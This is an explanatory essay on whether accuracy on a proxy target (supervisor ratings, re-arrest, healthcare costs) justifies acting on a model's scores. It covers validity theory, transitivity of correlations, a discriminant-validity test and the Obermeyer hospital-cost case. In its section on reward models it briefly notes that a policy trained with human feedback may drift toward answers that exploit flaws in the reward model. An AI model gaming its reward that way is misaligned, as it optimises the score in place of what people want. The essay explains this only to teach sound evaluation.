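# When Accuracy on a Proxy Target Justifies What an AI System Does

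## The argument from predictive accuracy and its five premises

Organisations often act on AI systems' predictions about people or texts. Hospitals use them to choose patients for extra care, lenders to price loans, employers to sort applicants, and AI companies to train chatbots. Developers often justify relying on such a system by citing its predictive accuracy, which is how closely its outputs match recorded outcomes in cases not used to train it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reviewed developers' claims for eight consequential systems and found three recurring claims: high accuracy, fairness across demographic groups, and savings in staff time.

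The appeal to accuracy has some force, which *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, traces to a worry about arbitrary decisions. A track coach who consistently picks runners by the colour of their sneakers still treats them arbitrarily, because the colour does nothing to help the team win. A statistical model gives weight to a criterion only as far as it predicts the chosen outcome, so there seems to be a reason for each criterion. Committees that write rules by hand often cannot give such a reason for each of theirs. The chapter cites Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang's study of housing assistance, in which authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents, though helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic purpose. The authorities rarely made their reasons explicit.

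An accurate model is accurate about something in particular, however, and that thing is seldom exactly what its users care about.

### Goal, target, score and action

Suppose an internet provider hires a few hundred people a year to answer customers' calls. The firm's goal is good job performance, meaning that new hires solve customers' problems and colleagues can rely on them. Neither an application form nor a worker's file shows this directly, but the files do contain a rating from 1 to 5 that a supervisor gives each worker after one year. This rating is the target, the recorded quantity that the firm trains a model to predict. It is a proxy target because it stands in for a goal that the firm cannot observe directly or cheaply. The model takes in an application (work history, test answers, available hours, a short letter) and outputs a score, here the estimated probability that the applicant,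 if hired, will earn a 4 or a 5. The action is to interview applicants who score above 0.7 and reject the rest without reading their applications.

According to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), the algorithm in effect groups past workers with similar applications and performance, then predicts for a new applicant something close to the matching group's average. Real employers have chosen similar targets. Wang and colleagues mention sales figures for sales staff, one-year retention for flight attendants and average client ratings for tutors. They also separate the goal, which they call the "construct", from the target for each of their eight systems, four of which appear here.

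| System | Goal | Target | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (courts) | Assess pretrial risk | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release a defendant or set bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Detect child maltreatment | Foster placement or repeated referrals within two years | Investigate a family or not |
| ImpactPro (health care) | Assess medical risk | Healthcare costs | Place a patient in a high-risk programme |
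| Upstart (lending) | Assess creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Offer a loan, and at what rate |

### Risk scores, preference predictors and reward models

All four systems in the table produce risk scores, including the hiring system, although the outcome it predicts is a welcome one. A risk score is a prediction that a person will have some outcome, which someone then uses to decide how to treat that person. A preference predictor is a model that predicts what a person will choose, approve of or want. One example is a model that orders a news feed by how likely the user is to click on each item. The click is the target, and the goal may be something like showing users articles they will be glad they read. Developers call a preference predictor a reward model when they use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs.

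Reward models are central to training from human feedback, the method that turned raw language models into usable assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on answers written by people. They then ask annotators which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, since comparing answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. They use these comparisons to train the reward model, which outputs a single number for any prompt and answer. In the usual formula, if answer A scores d points more than answer B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). This gives 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% for a lead of one point, and about 88% for a lead of two. Finally, developers adjust the policy, which is the language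 model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output, to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model, because the policy may otherwise drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces the method to work on Atari games and robots by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, which Ouyang and colleagues extended to large language models in 2022.

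The gap between target and goal exists here too. In one comparison that Liu, Shi and Sun reproduce, a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. The record includes the user's choice but not the reason for it. The user may have wanted the correct name, a fuller reply, or the caution. A reward model trained on many such records will predict choices, whatever mixture of reasons produced them.

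### Four measures of accuracy

Suppose the internet provider has one-year ratings for 2,500 workers. The firm trains its model on 2,000 of them and holds out the other 500. A model can fit chance patterns in its training data, and the firm can detect this only by testing the model on new cases. Of the 500 held-out workers, 300 earned a good rating (4 or 5) and 200 did not.

The simplest measure is the share of correct predictions. If the firm treats any score above 0.5 as a prediction of "good" and is correct for 350 of the 500 people, held-out accuracy is 70%. That is only 10 percentage points more than the firm would get by predicting "good" for everyone, which would be correct for 300 people, or 60%.

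Correlation measures how closely scores and ratings rise and fall together, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Suppose the firm finds a correlation of 0.42. The square of this is about 0.18, so the scores account for about 18% of the variation in ratings. If scores and ratings both follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen workers gets the higher rating about 64% of the time. A correlation of 0.42 is respectable for the field. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, put the average correlation between structured interviews and job performance at 0.42, after correcting for noise in the ratings, and no other selection tool in their comparison did better. Results varied considerably across settings, with the middle 80% ranging from 0.18 to 0.66.

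AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures only ranking. Pairing each of the 300 well-rated workers with each of the 200 others gives 60,000 pairs. If the well-rated worker has the higher score in 45,000 of them, the AUC is 0.75. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. According to the textbook chapter, typical deployed models score between 0.7 and 0.8, and Wang and colleagues report 0.68 to 0.81 for the hiring company HireVue across a range of industries. For reward models, the nearest equivalent is ranking accuracy, the share of labelled comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the highest score. It suits them because the comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction.

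A model is calibrated when its scores match how often the outcome occurs, so among 100 workers with a score of 0.8, about 80 should earn a good rating. Good ranking doesn't guarantee this. If the firm halved every score, the AUC would stay at 0.75, but a worker with an 80% chance of a good rating would now score 0.4 and fall below the cut-off for an interview. Conversely, a model that gave all 500 workers a score of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated but would rank nobody. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) therefore recommends assessing ranking and calibration separately, and adds utility, which is whether decisions made with the model turn out better on average. Utility differs from the other two because it depends on what people do with a score.

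### The argument

The argument from predictive accuracy starts with a figure such as the 0.75 above and ends with the claim that the firm may act on the scores. It needs five premises to connect the two.

1. The target stands for the goal.
2. The accuracy holds on the cases the system will meet.
3. The accuracy survives optimization against the score, meaning efforts by people or by another algorithm to obtain high scores.
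4. Acting on the prediction advances the goal.
5. The harm that remains is justified against the available alternatives.

On its own, a held-out test supports only part of premise 2. Critics have made many of the same points under other headings. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) requires at minimum that a system predict what it purports to predict, comply with the values of the people concerned, and stay dependable as conditions change. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections, including mismatched targets, unrepresentative training data, strategic behaviour, and good predictions that lead to bad decisions.

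The premises depend on one another. If ratings are a poor proxy for performance, hiring by predicted rating will probably not improve performance, so premises 1 and 4 seem to fail together. A practical way to distinguish the premises is to ask what would fix the problem. A better target fixes one failure but not another, which may need different data or a different use of the same score.

### How each premise can fail in the hiring example

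Suppose all the supervisors work days. They see the day staff handle difficult calls, but know the night staff mostly from complaints. Night workers solve as many problems as day workers but get lower ratings. The model learns this from the "available hours" field and gives low scores to people who can only work nights. Its predictions are correct, since these people would get lower ratings, next year's applicants resemble last year's, and nobody is gaming anything. The fault is in the rating, which psychologists would say lacks construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept its users take it to measure.

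Real ratings give some cause for this worry. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate at about 0.65. The correlation was 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other staff. Agreement between supervisors wouldn't show that the ratings are accurate, because both may favour the same visible people. Sackett and colleagues add that validation studies often leave unclear whether "overall performance" means the tasks themselves, helpfulness to colleagues, the absence of misconduct, or some blend.

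Now suppose the ratings are sound, but only workers the firm hired have them. For years the firm's recruiters took applicants without a school certificate only when a trusted employee vouched for them, and those hires did well. The application form has no field for vouching, so the model gives high scores to everyone without a certificate. The held-out test cannot reveal this error because the 500 held-out workers came through the same recruiters. Premise 2 fails here, and only data on a wider range of applicants would show it.

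Most employers are in some version of this position. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring tests. Eight built their tests on data from a client's past and current employees, which don't show how rejected applicants would have done. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) began with 258,527 applications to one large firm, but compared algorithm scores with mid-year ratings for only 180 workers. An accuracy figure from past hires may be too high or too low. It may be too low because a group that recruiters have already filtered varies less than the applicant pool, and Sackett and colleagues note that correlations are lower in such groups. In medicine, outsiders can sometimes check a developer's figures. Epic, a health software company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its tool to predict sepsis, but a later study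 found 0.63, as Wang and colleagues recount.

Premise 3 concerns a change that the score causes. Suppose applicants who tailored their letters to the job did turn out better, because tailoring took care and care matters on the phone. Once applicants learn that letters count, they have a chatbot write them. Every letter is then well tailored, and the scores rise even though the applicants are no better than before.

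Something close to this happened on Freelancer.com, an online labour market that introduced a one-click AI letter writer in April 2023. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed more than five million applications and found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by about 52% after the launch. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores instead. This is indirect evidence that the letters had become less informative, because callbacks reflect employers' beliefs rather than workers' performance. The release of GPT-4 a month earlier also makes it a little harder to attribute the change to the tool. A theoretical paper, *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), proves that as applicants' ability to manipulate their reports becomes more uneven, the benefit of using those reports shrinks towards zero under any screening rule. If every applicant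 could add ten points, the ranking would stay the same, but if some can add thirty and others none, it mostly reflects who can add points. With a reward model, no rumour has to spread, because training is a search for outputs that score highly.

A score can pass all of these tests and still do no good. Suppose the firm also uses its model to assign mentors to the new hires with the lowest scores. The model correctly predicts that they will struggle, but many of them struggle because of a two-hour commute, which a mentor can't shorten. Other new hires, with middling scores, would have gained a lot from a mentor but never get one. The firm needed to know whom mentoring would help, and it could not learn that by predicting ratings more accurately. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue on such grounds that an institution that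 adopts a predictive model is changing a policy, and should evaluate how the change affects people's outcomes.

Perhaps the firm should not hire this way even if the ratings are fair, the accuracy holds, nobody games the letters, and the people hired are better than before. It would still turn away many applicants who would have done well, and far more of them from one ethnic group than from others (a disparate impact, in legal terms). Whether that is acceptable depends on what else the firm could do, and figures from ordinary selection tests show how much the alternatives can matter. Tests of cognitive ability show the largest average gap between White and Black test-takers of any tool that Sackett and colleagues reviewed. On older estimates, dropping the ability test from a set of six selection tools cut the correlation with performance from 0.66 to 0.46. On their revised estimates, it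 cuts the correlation from 0.61 to 0.56. An employer who would accept the disparity to avoid the first drop might well not accept it to avoid the second.

The comparison can also favour the model. Raghavan and colleagues report the vendors' reply that subjective evaluations and skewed historical samples affect human hiring at least as much, and concede that better alternatives are not obvious. Unstructured interviews, which have no set questions, have an average correlation of only 0.19 with job performance. A firm that relies on them could improve its hiring with a fairly weak model, while a firm that already runs good structured interviews might gain nothing from a much stronger model.

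## How to test whether a target stands for the goal

The internet provider has no record of true job performance to check its ratings against. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence, and between the 1950s and the 1990s they worked out what kinds of evidence can support a measure of something nobody can observe.

### Validation without a true answer

Psychologists had commonly judged a test by its correlation with a criterion, an outcome that the tester already cared about. An employer who doesn't care whether applicants can arrange blocks may still use a block test if the results predict how well people do the job. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered cases where no available criterion is fully adequate. Testers who tried to validate each imperfect criterion against a better one would never finish. Cronbach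 and Meehl proposed that testers instead write down what the quality being tested (the "construct") should and should not be associated with, and check as many of these expectations as they can.

Their example is a test whose results correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The tester can use it to predict sweating without interpreting the correlation, but needs more evidence to claim that it measures proneness to anxiety, because the students who sweat may simply be the most ambitious ones. The tester then finds that the results correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Of the two explanations, only anxiety fits the whole pattern. The internet provider's AUC of 0.75, like the correlation with sweating,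 is a plain fact about ratings, and the firm needs further evidence to claim that it is choosing good workers.

Cronbach and Meehl also wanted testers to estimate how valid a test is, or at least to set upper and lower limits on its validity. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in its results has nothing to do with creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with a relevant laboratory task tentatively suggests that at least 36% of the reliable variation is due to creativity. The share due to creativity is then between 36% and 84%. Schimmack says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists do this kind of work, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

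A measure can be better than the criterion that first justified it. People first judged thermometers by their own sense of hot and cold. But observers agreed more closely when they used a thermometer, they measured nearly constant melting points, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands. Similarly, a model trained on supervisors' ratings could measure performance better than the ratings do, since it may average out the quirks of individual supervisors. It would not average out an error that all of them share, such as the low ratings for night staff, and the firm would need evidence other than ratings to discover the improvement.

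### Agreement between independent methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked for two kinds of evidence together. Measures of the same quality by independent methods should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different qualities should agree less (discriminant validity). Two measures can agree merely because they share a method, so Campbell and Fiske wanted testers to measure several qualities by several methods and compare all the correlations.

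Ratings are especially prone to this. In data from 1934 that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children seem to have given their general impression of each classmate, whichever trait they were rating. In another study, military officers and their subordinates rated the officers on eleven kinds of leadership behaviour. The two groups' ratings of the same behaviour correlated more strongly than their ratings of different behaviours in only one of the eleven cases, where the correlation was 0.29.

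A test of social intelligence from the 1930s is a classic failure of discriminant validity. Three of its parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of a test of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. The results gave no evidence of a separate social ability.

The internet provider could compare its ratings with the share of each worker's customers who have to call again about the same problem, which does not depend on what any supervisor sees. The firm should also check whether the ratings follow that share more closely than they follow, say, how often a worker talks to the supervisor.

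### From tests to algorithms

Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) brought these ideas to computer science, where researchers had mostly checked predictions on held-out data without questioning the choice of target. Coston and colleagues turned similar ideas into questions for an agency to discuss before it adopts a predictive tool, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies them to language models that grade other models' answers. Besides convergent and discriminant validity, three other kinds of validity matter for premise 1.

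Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers everything relevant to the goal and nothing else. People assess it mainly by argument and expert opinion. Income has poor content validity as a measure of socioeconomic status, since a rich artist may earn very little in a given year.

Jacobs and Wallach say a measure has predictive validity if it predicts other things related to the goal that were not used to build it. They stress that a held-out test does not show this, because it only compares scores with more of the same target. Cronbach and Meehl had used "predictive validity" for the correlation between a test and any later criterion, which is much closer to held-out accuracy, so a developer who cites the term may mean either. Coston and colleagues give an example of the stronger kind, in which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool's score for the risk of foster placement also identified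 children who were more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. Hospitals keep those records independently of the agency that decides on placement, so this is better evidence than agreement with a second figure from the same agency. It is stronger evidence that placement stands for physical harm than that it stands for neglect, which often leaves no injury.

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), Messick treated the adequacy of a test as a scientific question and the appropriateness of its use as an ethical one. By *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he had put both under construct validity, but he counted harm against a test's validity only if it came from a fault in the measurement. He regarded harm from using a measure that accurately reveals a real difference between groups as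 a problem of social policy. This distinction separates premise 1 from premise 5. Jacobs and Wallach are stricter and hold that people should not use a measure if the consequences would compromise values they want to uphold.

A measure can have discriminant validity and still correlate with measures of other things. Jacobs and Wallach point out that in the United States a sound measure of socioeconomic status should correlate with race, because the two are related there. Tests of convergent validity can also mislead. A risk score trained on re-arrests will probably agree with other scores trained on re-arrests, even if arrests are a poor record of crime.

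### Leaving something out and letting something in

Messick grouped the faults of a measure into two kinds. The measure may leave out part of the quality it is meant to capture ("construct underrepresentation"), or its results may vary for reasons unrelated to that quality ("construct-irrelevant variance"). The second kind can lower or raise scores. A history exam that requires very good reading gives low marks to people who know history but read slowly, while clues in the wording of the questions help people who notice them to answer without knowing any history.

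Most measures both leave out part of the goal and include things that don't belong to it. Re-arrest, the target of the COMPAS risk score, leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. The internet provider's ratings may leave out help given to colleagues and include how visible a worker is to the supervisor. These two faults need different remedies. Adding peer reviews to the target would bring in the missing help, but visibility would still affect the supervisor's ratings. To remove that effect, the firm would have to change how supervisors learn about people's work.

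### Five sources of target variable bias

An algorithm's target raises some problems that a psychological test does not, because past decisions partly determine which outcomes are recorded. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes five ways that recorded outcomes can differ systematically from the outcome decision-makers care about. The paper calls these target variable bias.

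| Source of bias | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The target differs systematically from the goal | Supervisors' ratings stand in for job performance |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcomes | A tutor helped a struggling student, so the record shows a pass |
| Selective labels | Only some decisions allow the outcome to appear | Courts see re-arrests only among defendants they released |
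| Selection bias | Past decision-makers treated some groups differently, which distorts those groups' share of the data | Courts denied bail more often to some groups, and models predict re-arrest less well for them |
| Confounding | Something absent from the data affected both the decision and the outcome | A social worker acted on what a caller said on the phone |

Of the five problems, only measurement error can arise when the decision doesn't influence the outcome, as when annotators label comments as toxic. Most consequential decisions do influence the outcome, so the other four can arise too. The low ratings for night staff are a case of measurement error. The case of the applicants without a school certificate involves both selective labels and confounding, because the firm has no ratings for those it rejected and no record of who vouched for the rest. So the list covers problems with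 premise 2 as well as premise 1.

Intervention effects fall between the two. The record that the tutored student passed is accurate, but a school deciding whom to tutor needs to know who would fail without help. A model trained on such records will underestimate the risk for the students whom tutoring helped most.

Guerdan and colleagues split a developer's work into two steps. In the measurement step, the developer picks or constructs a target to approximate the goal. In the prediction step, the developer trains a model to predict that target. Held-out data can test the prediction step but not the measurement step, because no data set contains the goal.

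They recommend several checks on the first step. In outcome cross-validation, the developer trains a model on one target and then tests it against other plausible ones, as in the comparison of foster placement with hospital visits. In the Oracle Test, a thought experiment they take from Chouldechova and colleagues, the developer considers what worries would remain if a model predicted the target perfectly. A perfect forecast of ratings would still lead the internet provider to reject good night-shift workers, so a more accurate model would not fix the problem.

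### What two correlations guarantee

Suppose the firm's scores correlate at 0.8 with ratings, and a careful study of a few workers finds that ratings correlate at 0.5 with real performance. From these two figures alone, the correlation between scores and real performance could be anything from about −0.12 to 0.92, so the firm can't conclude that it is even positive.

Cook (2019) explains in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* that you can picture each variable as an arrow and the correlation between two variables as the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, and 0.5 to 60 degrees. If the score is 37 degrees from the target and the target is 60 degrees from the goal, the angle between the score and the goal can be anywhere from 23 to 97 degrees, so their correlation can be anywhere from 0.92 to −0.12.

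In symbols, let a be the correlation between score and target and b the correlation between target and goal. The correlation between score and goal must then lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Here ab is 0.4 and the square root is √(0.36 × 0.75), or about 0.52. When a and b are both positive, the lower limit is above zero exactly when ab is greater than the square root. Squaring both sides gives a²b² > 1 − a² − b² + a²b², which simplifies to

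a² + b² > 1.

*Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* gives the same condition. The sign of the third correlation is known only if the squares of the other two sum to more than 1. In the example, they sum to 0.89. If scores correlate with ratings at 0.8, ratings must correlate with performance at more than 0.6 to meet the condition.

Both extremes can occur in a simple model where ratings depend on two unrelated things, skill and visibility, with weights of 0.5 and 0.87, and skill is the goal. One hiring score gives skill a weight of 0.92 and visibility 0.39. Another gives visibility 0.99 and skill −0.12. Both correlate at 0.8 with ratings, so a held-out test on ratings could not distinguish them. Yet the first score tracks skill closely, while the second tends slightly to rank less skilled people higher.

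Real hiring scores fall well short of the guarantee. A score that correlates at 0.42 with ratings, as in the earlier example, would meet it only if the ratings correlated with performance at more than 0.91. But two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate at only about 0.65, so a single supervisor's rating can correlate at no more than about 0.81 (the square root of 0.65) with any quality unrelated to that supervisor's personal quirks.

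A score may still track the goal even when the correlations don't guarantee it. *When is correlation transitive?*, a LessWrong post with a discussion beneath it, treats the product ab, here 0.4, as a reasonable estimate of the correlation between score and goal for someone who knows only a and b. The product is exactly right if the score is connected with the goal only through the target and the goal rises linearly with the target. If that relationship isn't linear, even the sign can be wrong, according to *Qualitative Evaluation of Associations by the Transitivity of the Association Signs* (2014). But developers usually know more than the two correlations, and what they know can show that the product is too high. For example, the "available hours" field on the application form helps predict ratings because it tracks the part of the ratings that is foreign to the goal.

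### A test for one suspected foreign part

A developer who can name the foreign part can test for it directly. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (January 2026), the statistician Amanda Coston proposed a test of whether a score is at least as good at predicting something it shouldn't as it is at predicting reasonable stand-ins for the goal. Her example is a law school that wants to admit applicants who will do well. The developer trained the score to predict, from admission test results and college grades, whether first-year grades would be above the median. The test has five steps.

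1. The analyst names the permissible outcomes, here first-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar exam. The analyst also names an impermissible one, such as race or gender.
2. On one part of the data, the analyst fits a separate curve for each outcome that converts the score into a probability. Each applicant's single score now gives four probabilities, one per outcome.
3. On a different set of applicants, the analyst computes a loss for each outcome, meaning a penalty that grows the further the probability was from what happened.
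4. The analyst ranks each applicant's four losses from smallest to largest, and averages the rank of the impermissible outcome over all applicants. If the four losses were interchangeable, this average would be about 2.5.
5. The analyst shuffles the four losses within each applicant many times to see how high the average rank gets by chance. If the real average is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones, the verdict is DISCRIMINANT. Otherwise it is INDISCRIMINANT.

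If there is only one permissible outcome, the analyst compares the two losses directly. When testing several models or impermissible outcomes, the analyst has to use a stricter threshold, because running more tests makes a pass by chance more likely.

A verdict of DISCRIMINANT is evidence that the score predicts the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one, and the test is designed to keep the chance of reaching it wrongly at about 5%. INDISCRIMINANT is inconclusive, because the score may not predict them better or the sample may be too small to show that it does. The test allows some correlation between the score and race or gender, since either may be related to the goal itself. If INDISCRIMINANT persists with plenty of data, Coston advises developers to reconsider the target and the task before they adjust the model.

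The law school score passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of applicants and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A second model, whose training penalised it for encoding race, also did not pass. Both models would have passed without the separate curves in step 2. Coston concludes that the scores still contained information about race and that the curves recovered it.

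The race result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the curves do not remove every effect of how common an outcome is. About 93% of the applicants in the data were white, while about half had above-median first-year grades. After step 2, a score with no information would give every applicant a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Under the logarithmic loss that Coston uses, the average penalty would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades. Race would look much better predicted than grades, and this useless score would also come out as INDISCRIMINANT.

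The AUC gives better grounds for concern, since a common outcome does not inflate it. The first model's AUC was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar and 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome it was trained to predict. The second model's result is hard to interpret. Its scores correlated at only 0.10 with race and 0.14 to 0.21 with the permissible outcomes.

Coston also applied the test to COMPAS, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome. The result was INDISCRIMINANT both for being under 25 and for being Black. The score narrowly missed the threshold on race, with a p-value of 0.0255 where the test required 0.025, and missed it by a wide margin on age. But people under 25 were a minority, making up only a third of even the highest-scoring tenth, so the same problem with common and rare outcomes arises. The AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for age.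 These figures don't settle whether COMPAS does much more than identify young defendants.

A clear pass would not have vindicated COMPAS either. Coston notes that a score could predict re-arrest much better than age or race even if re-arrest were a poor stand-in for crime. The test can rule out an influence unrelated to the goal only if somebody has thought to name it, and other evidence is needed to show that the permissible outcomes are good stand-ins for the goal.

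### When people disagree about the goal

All of these methods assume there is something for the target to match. But managers at the internet provider may think a good worker finishes calls quickly, while customers want someone who stays on the line until the problem is solved. If the two groups mean different things by "good performance", it is unclear what a validation study could show.

Cronbach and Meehl accepted much of this. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. They held that public validation is impossible unless the users of a concept broadly agree on what it is related to. Someone who rejects the tester's theory has to validate the test again for their own purposes.

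Jacobs and Wallach reply that developers need not wait for agreement on what the goal means. They can state which definition they have adopted and test the target against it. Critics can then see whether they object to the measurement or to the definition. Messick's example of mathematics shows why the definition matters. Skill in explaining mathematical ideas distorts scores on a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics called "mathematical power". An exam that requires explanations could therefore be a faulty test of mathematical knowledge and a sound test of mathematical power.

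People also rarely disagree completely about what a goal means, and some targets fail on any reasonable definition. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience. A model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. People who disagree about what makes a good teacher can still agree that he did not improve that much in a year.

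Where the dispute is real, a firm can test its target against each definition. If the managers' and customers' definitions would lead it to hire mostly the same people, it can go ahead without choosing between them. If not, more data on ratings won't resolve the dispute, and someone has to decide whose definition counts. Jacobs and Wallach worry that developers make such choices in the mathematics of a model, where the people most affected are least able to contest them. Applicants rejected by the internet provider, for instance, would know only that they hadn't been invited to an interview.

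## Risk scores that predicted the wrong thing well

The internet provider is invented. The best-documented real case comes from American hospitals, which run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments with their doctors. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose the patients. By industry estimates, companies apply such scores to roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used scores. They had access to its inputs, its target and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders can rarely get.

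### Cost as a stand-in for need

The study covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. Its target was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically marked patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

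The score predicted its target, cost, about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later incurred $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only the score's calibration on cost for each race would have found almost nothing wrong.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses could not fully explain the gap.

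This happened because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. When Obermeyer and colleagues also accounted for which conditions patients had, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The likely causes include trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, lower trust in doctors, and doctors' own attitudes. The study doesn't establish how much each contributes.

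A developer would not have noticed any of this from average costs. Black patients in the sample cost 12% more on average than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540), but they had 58% more chronic conditions.

### Why a better forecast of cost would not have helped

Suppose two patients have the same illnesses. Care for the first will cost $10,000 next year, and care for the second will cost $8,200 because he has trouble getting to a clinic. A perfect forecast of cost ranks the first patient higher. If each additional chronic condition added $1,800 to a patient's bill, the second patient would need one more condition to get the same score as the first. More data or a better model would only make the algorithm rank them in this order more reliably.

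Extra information can make the choice of patients worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 available predictors and one with only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. They then counted how many of the patients each model would have enrolled had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model enrolled more of these patients at every programme size, and it also enrolled more Black patients. Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects how easily a patient gets care, which has little to do with how ill the patient is.

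A little algebra shows when an extra input does harm. Suppose a model already uses some inputs, and a developer adds one more, Z, to improve its prediction of the target. Let c be the weight that the model gives to Z. Among cases that are alike on the other inputs, let V be the average variance of Z and K its average covariance with the goal. If the prediction is linear in Z, adding Z changes the mean squared error on the goal by

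c²V − 2cK.

The first term is always positive, and the second cannot offset it if Z is unrelated to the goal, or related to the goal and the target in opposite directions. The error then rises, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove. When c is positive, adding Z helps only if K/V is greater than c/2. Roughly, Z must be at least half as strongly related to the goal as it is to the target. A developer can learn c and V from held-out data on the target, but not K.

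The usual advice to include everything holds if the target differs from the goal only by random noise, but cost differed systematically from need.

### What a different target did

Obermeyer and colleagues first measured the disparity with a simulation. They replaced White patients above a cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients marked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Mullainathan, in *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, gives 36.1% for the same kind of swap, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. The swap also relies on how ill patients turned out to be, which is information no model has in advance.

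Retraining gives a more realistic idea of what a hospital could achieve. The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, changing only the target, and tested them on the rest. The table shows what the 3% of patients each model ranked highest accounted for.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
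|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicts the other two targets reasonably well, and a developer could have defended any of the three, but the Black share nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Even the last row may understate Black patients' need, because someone who rarely sees a doctor probably has fewer diagnoses on record.

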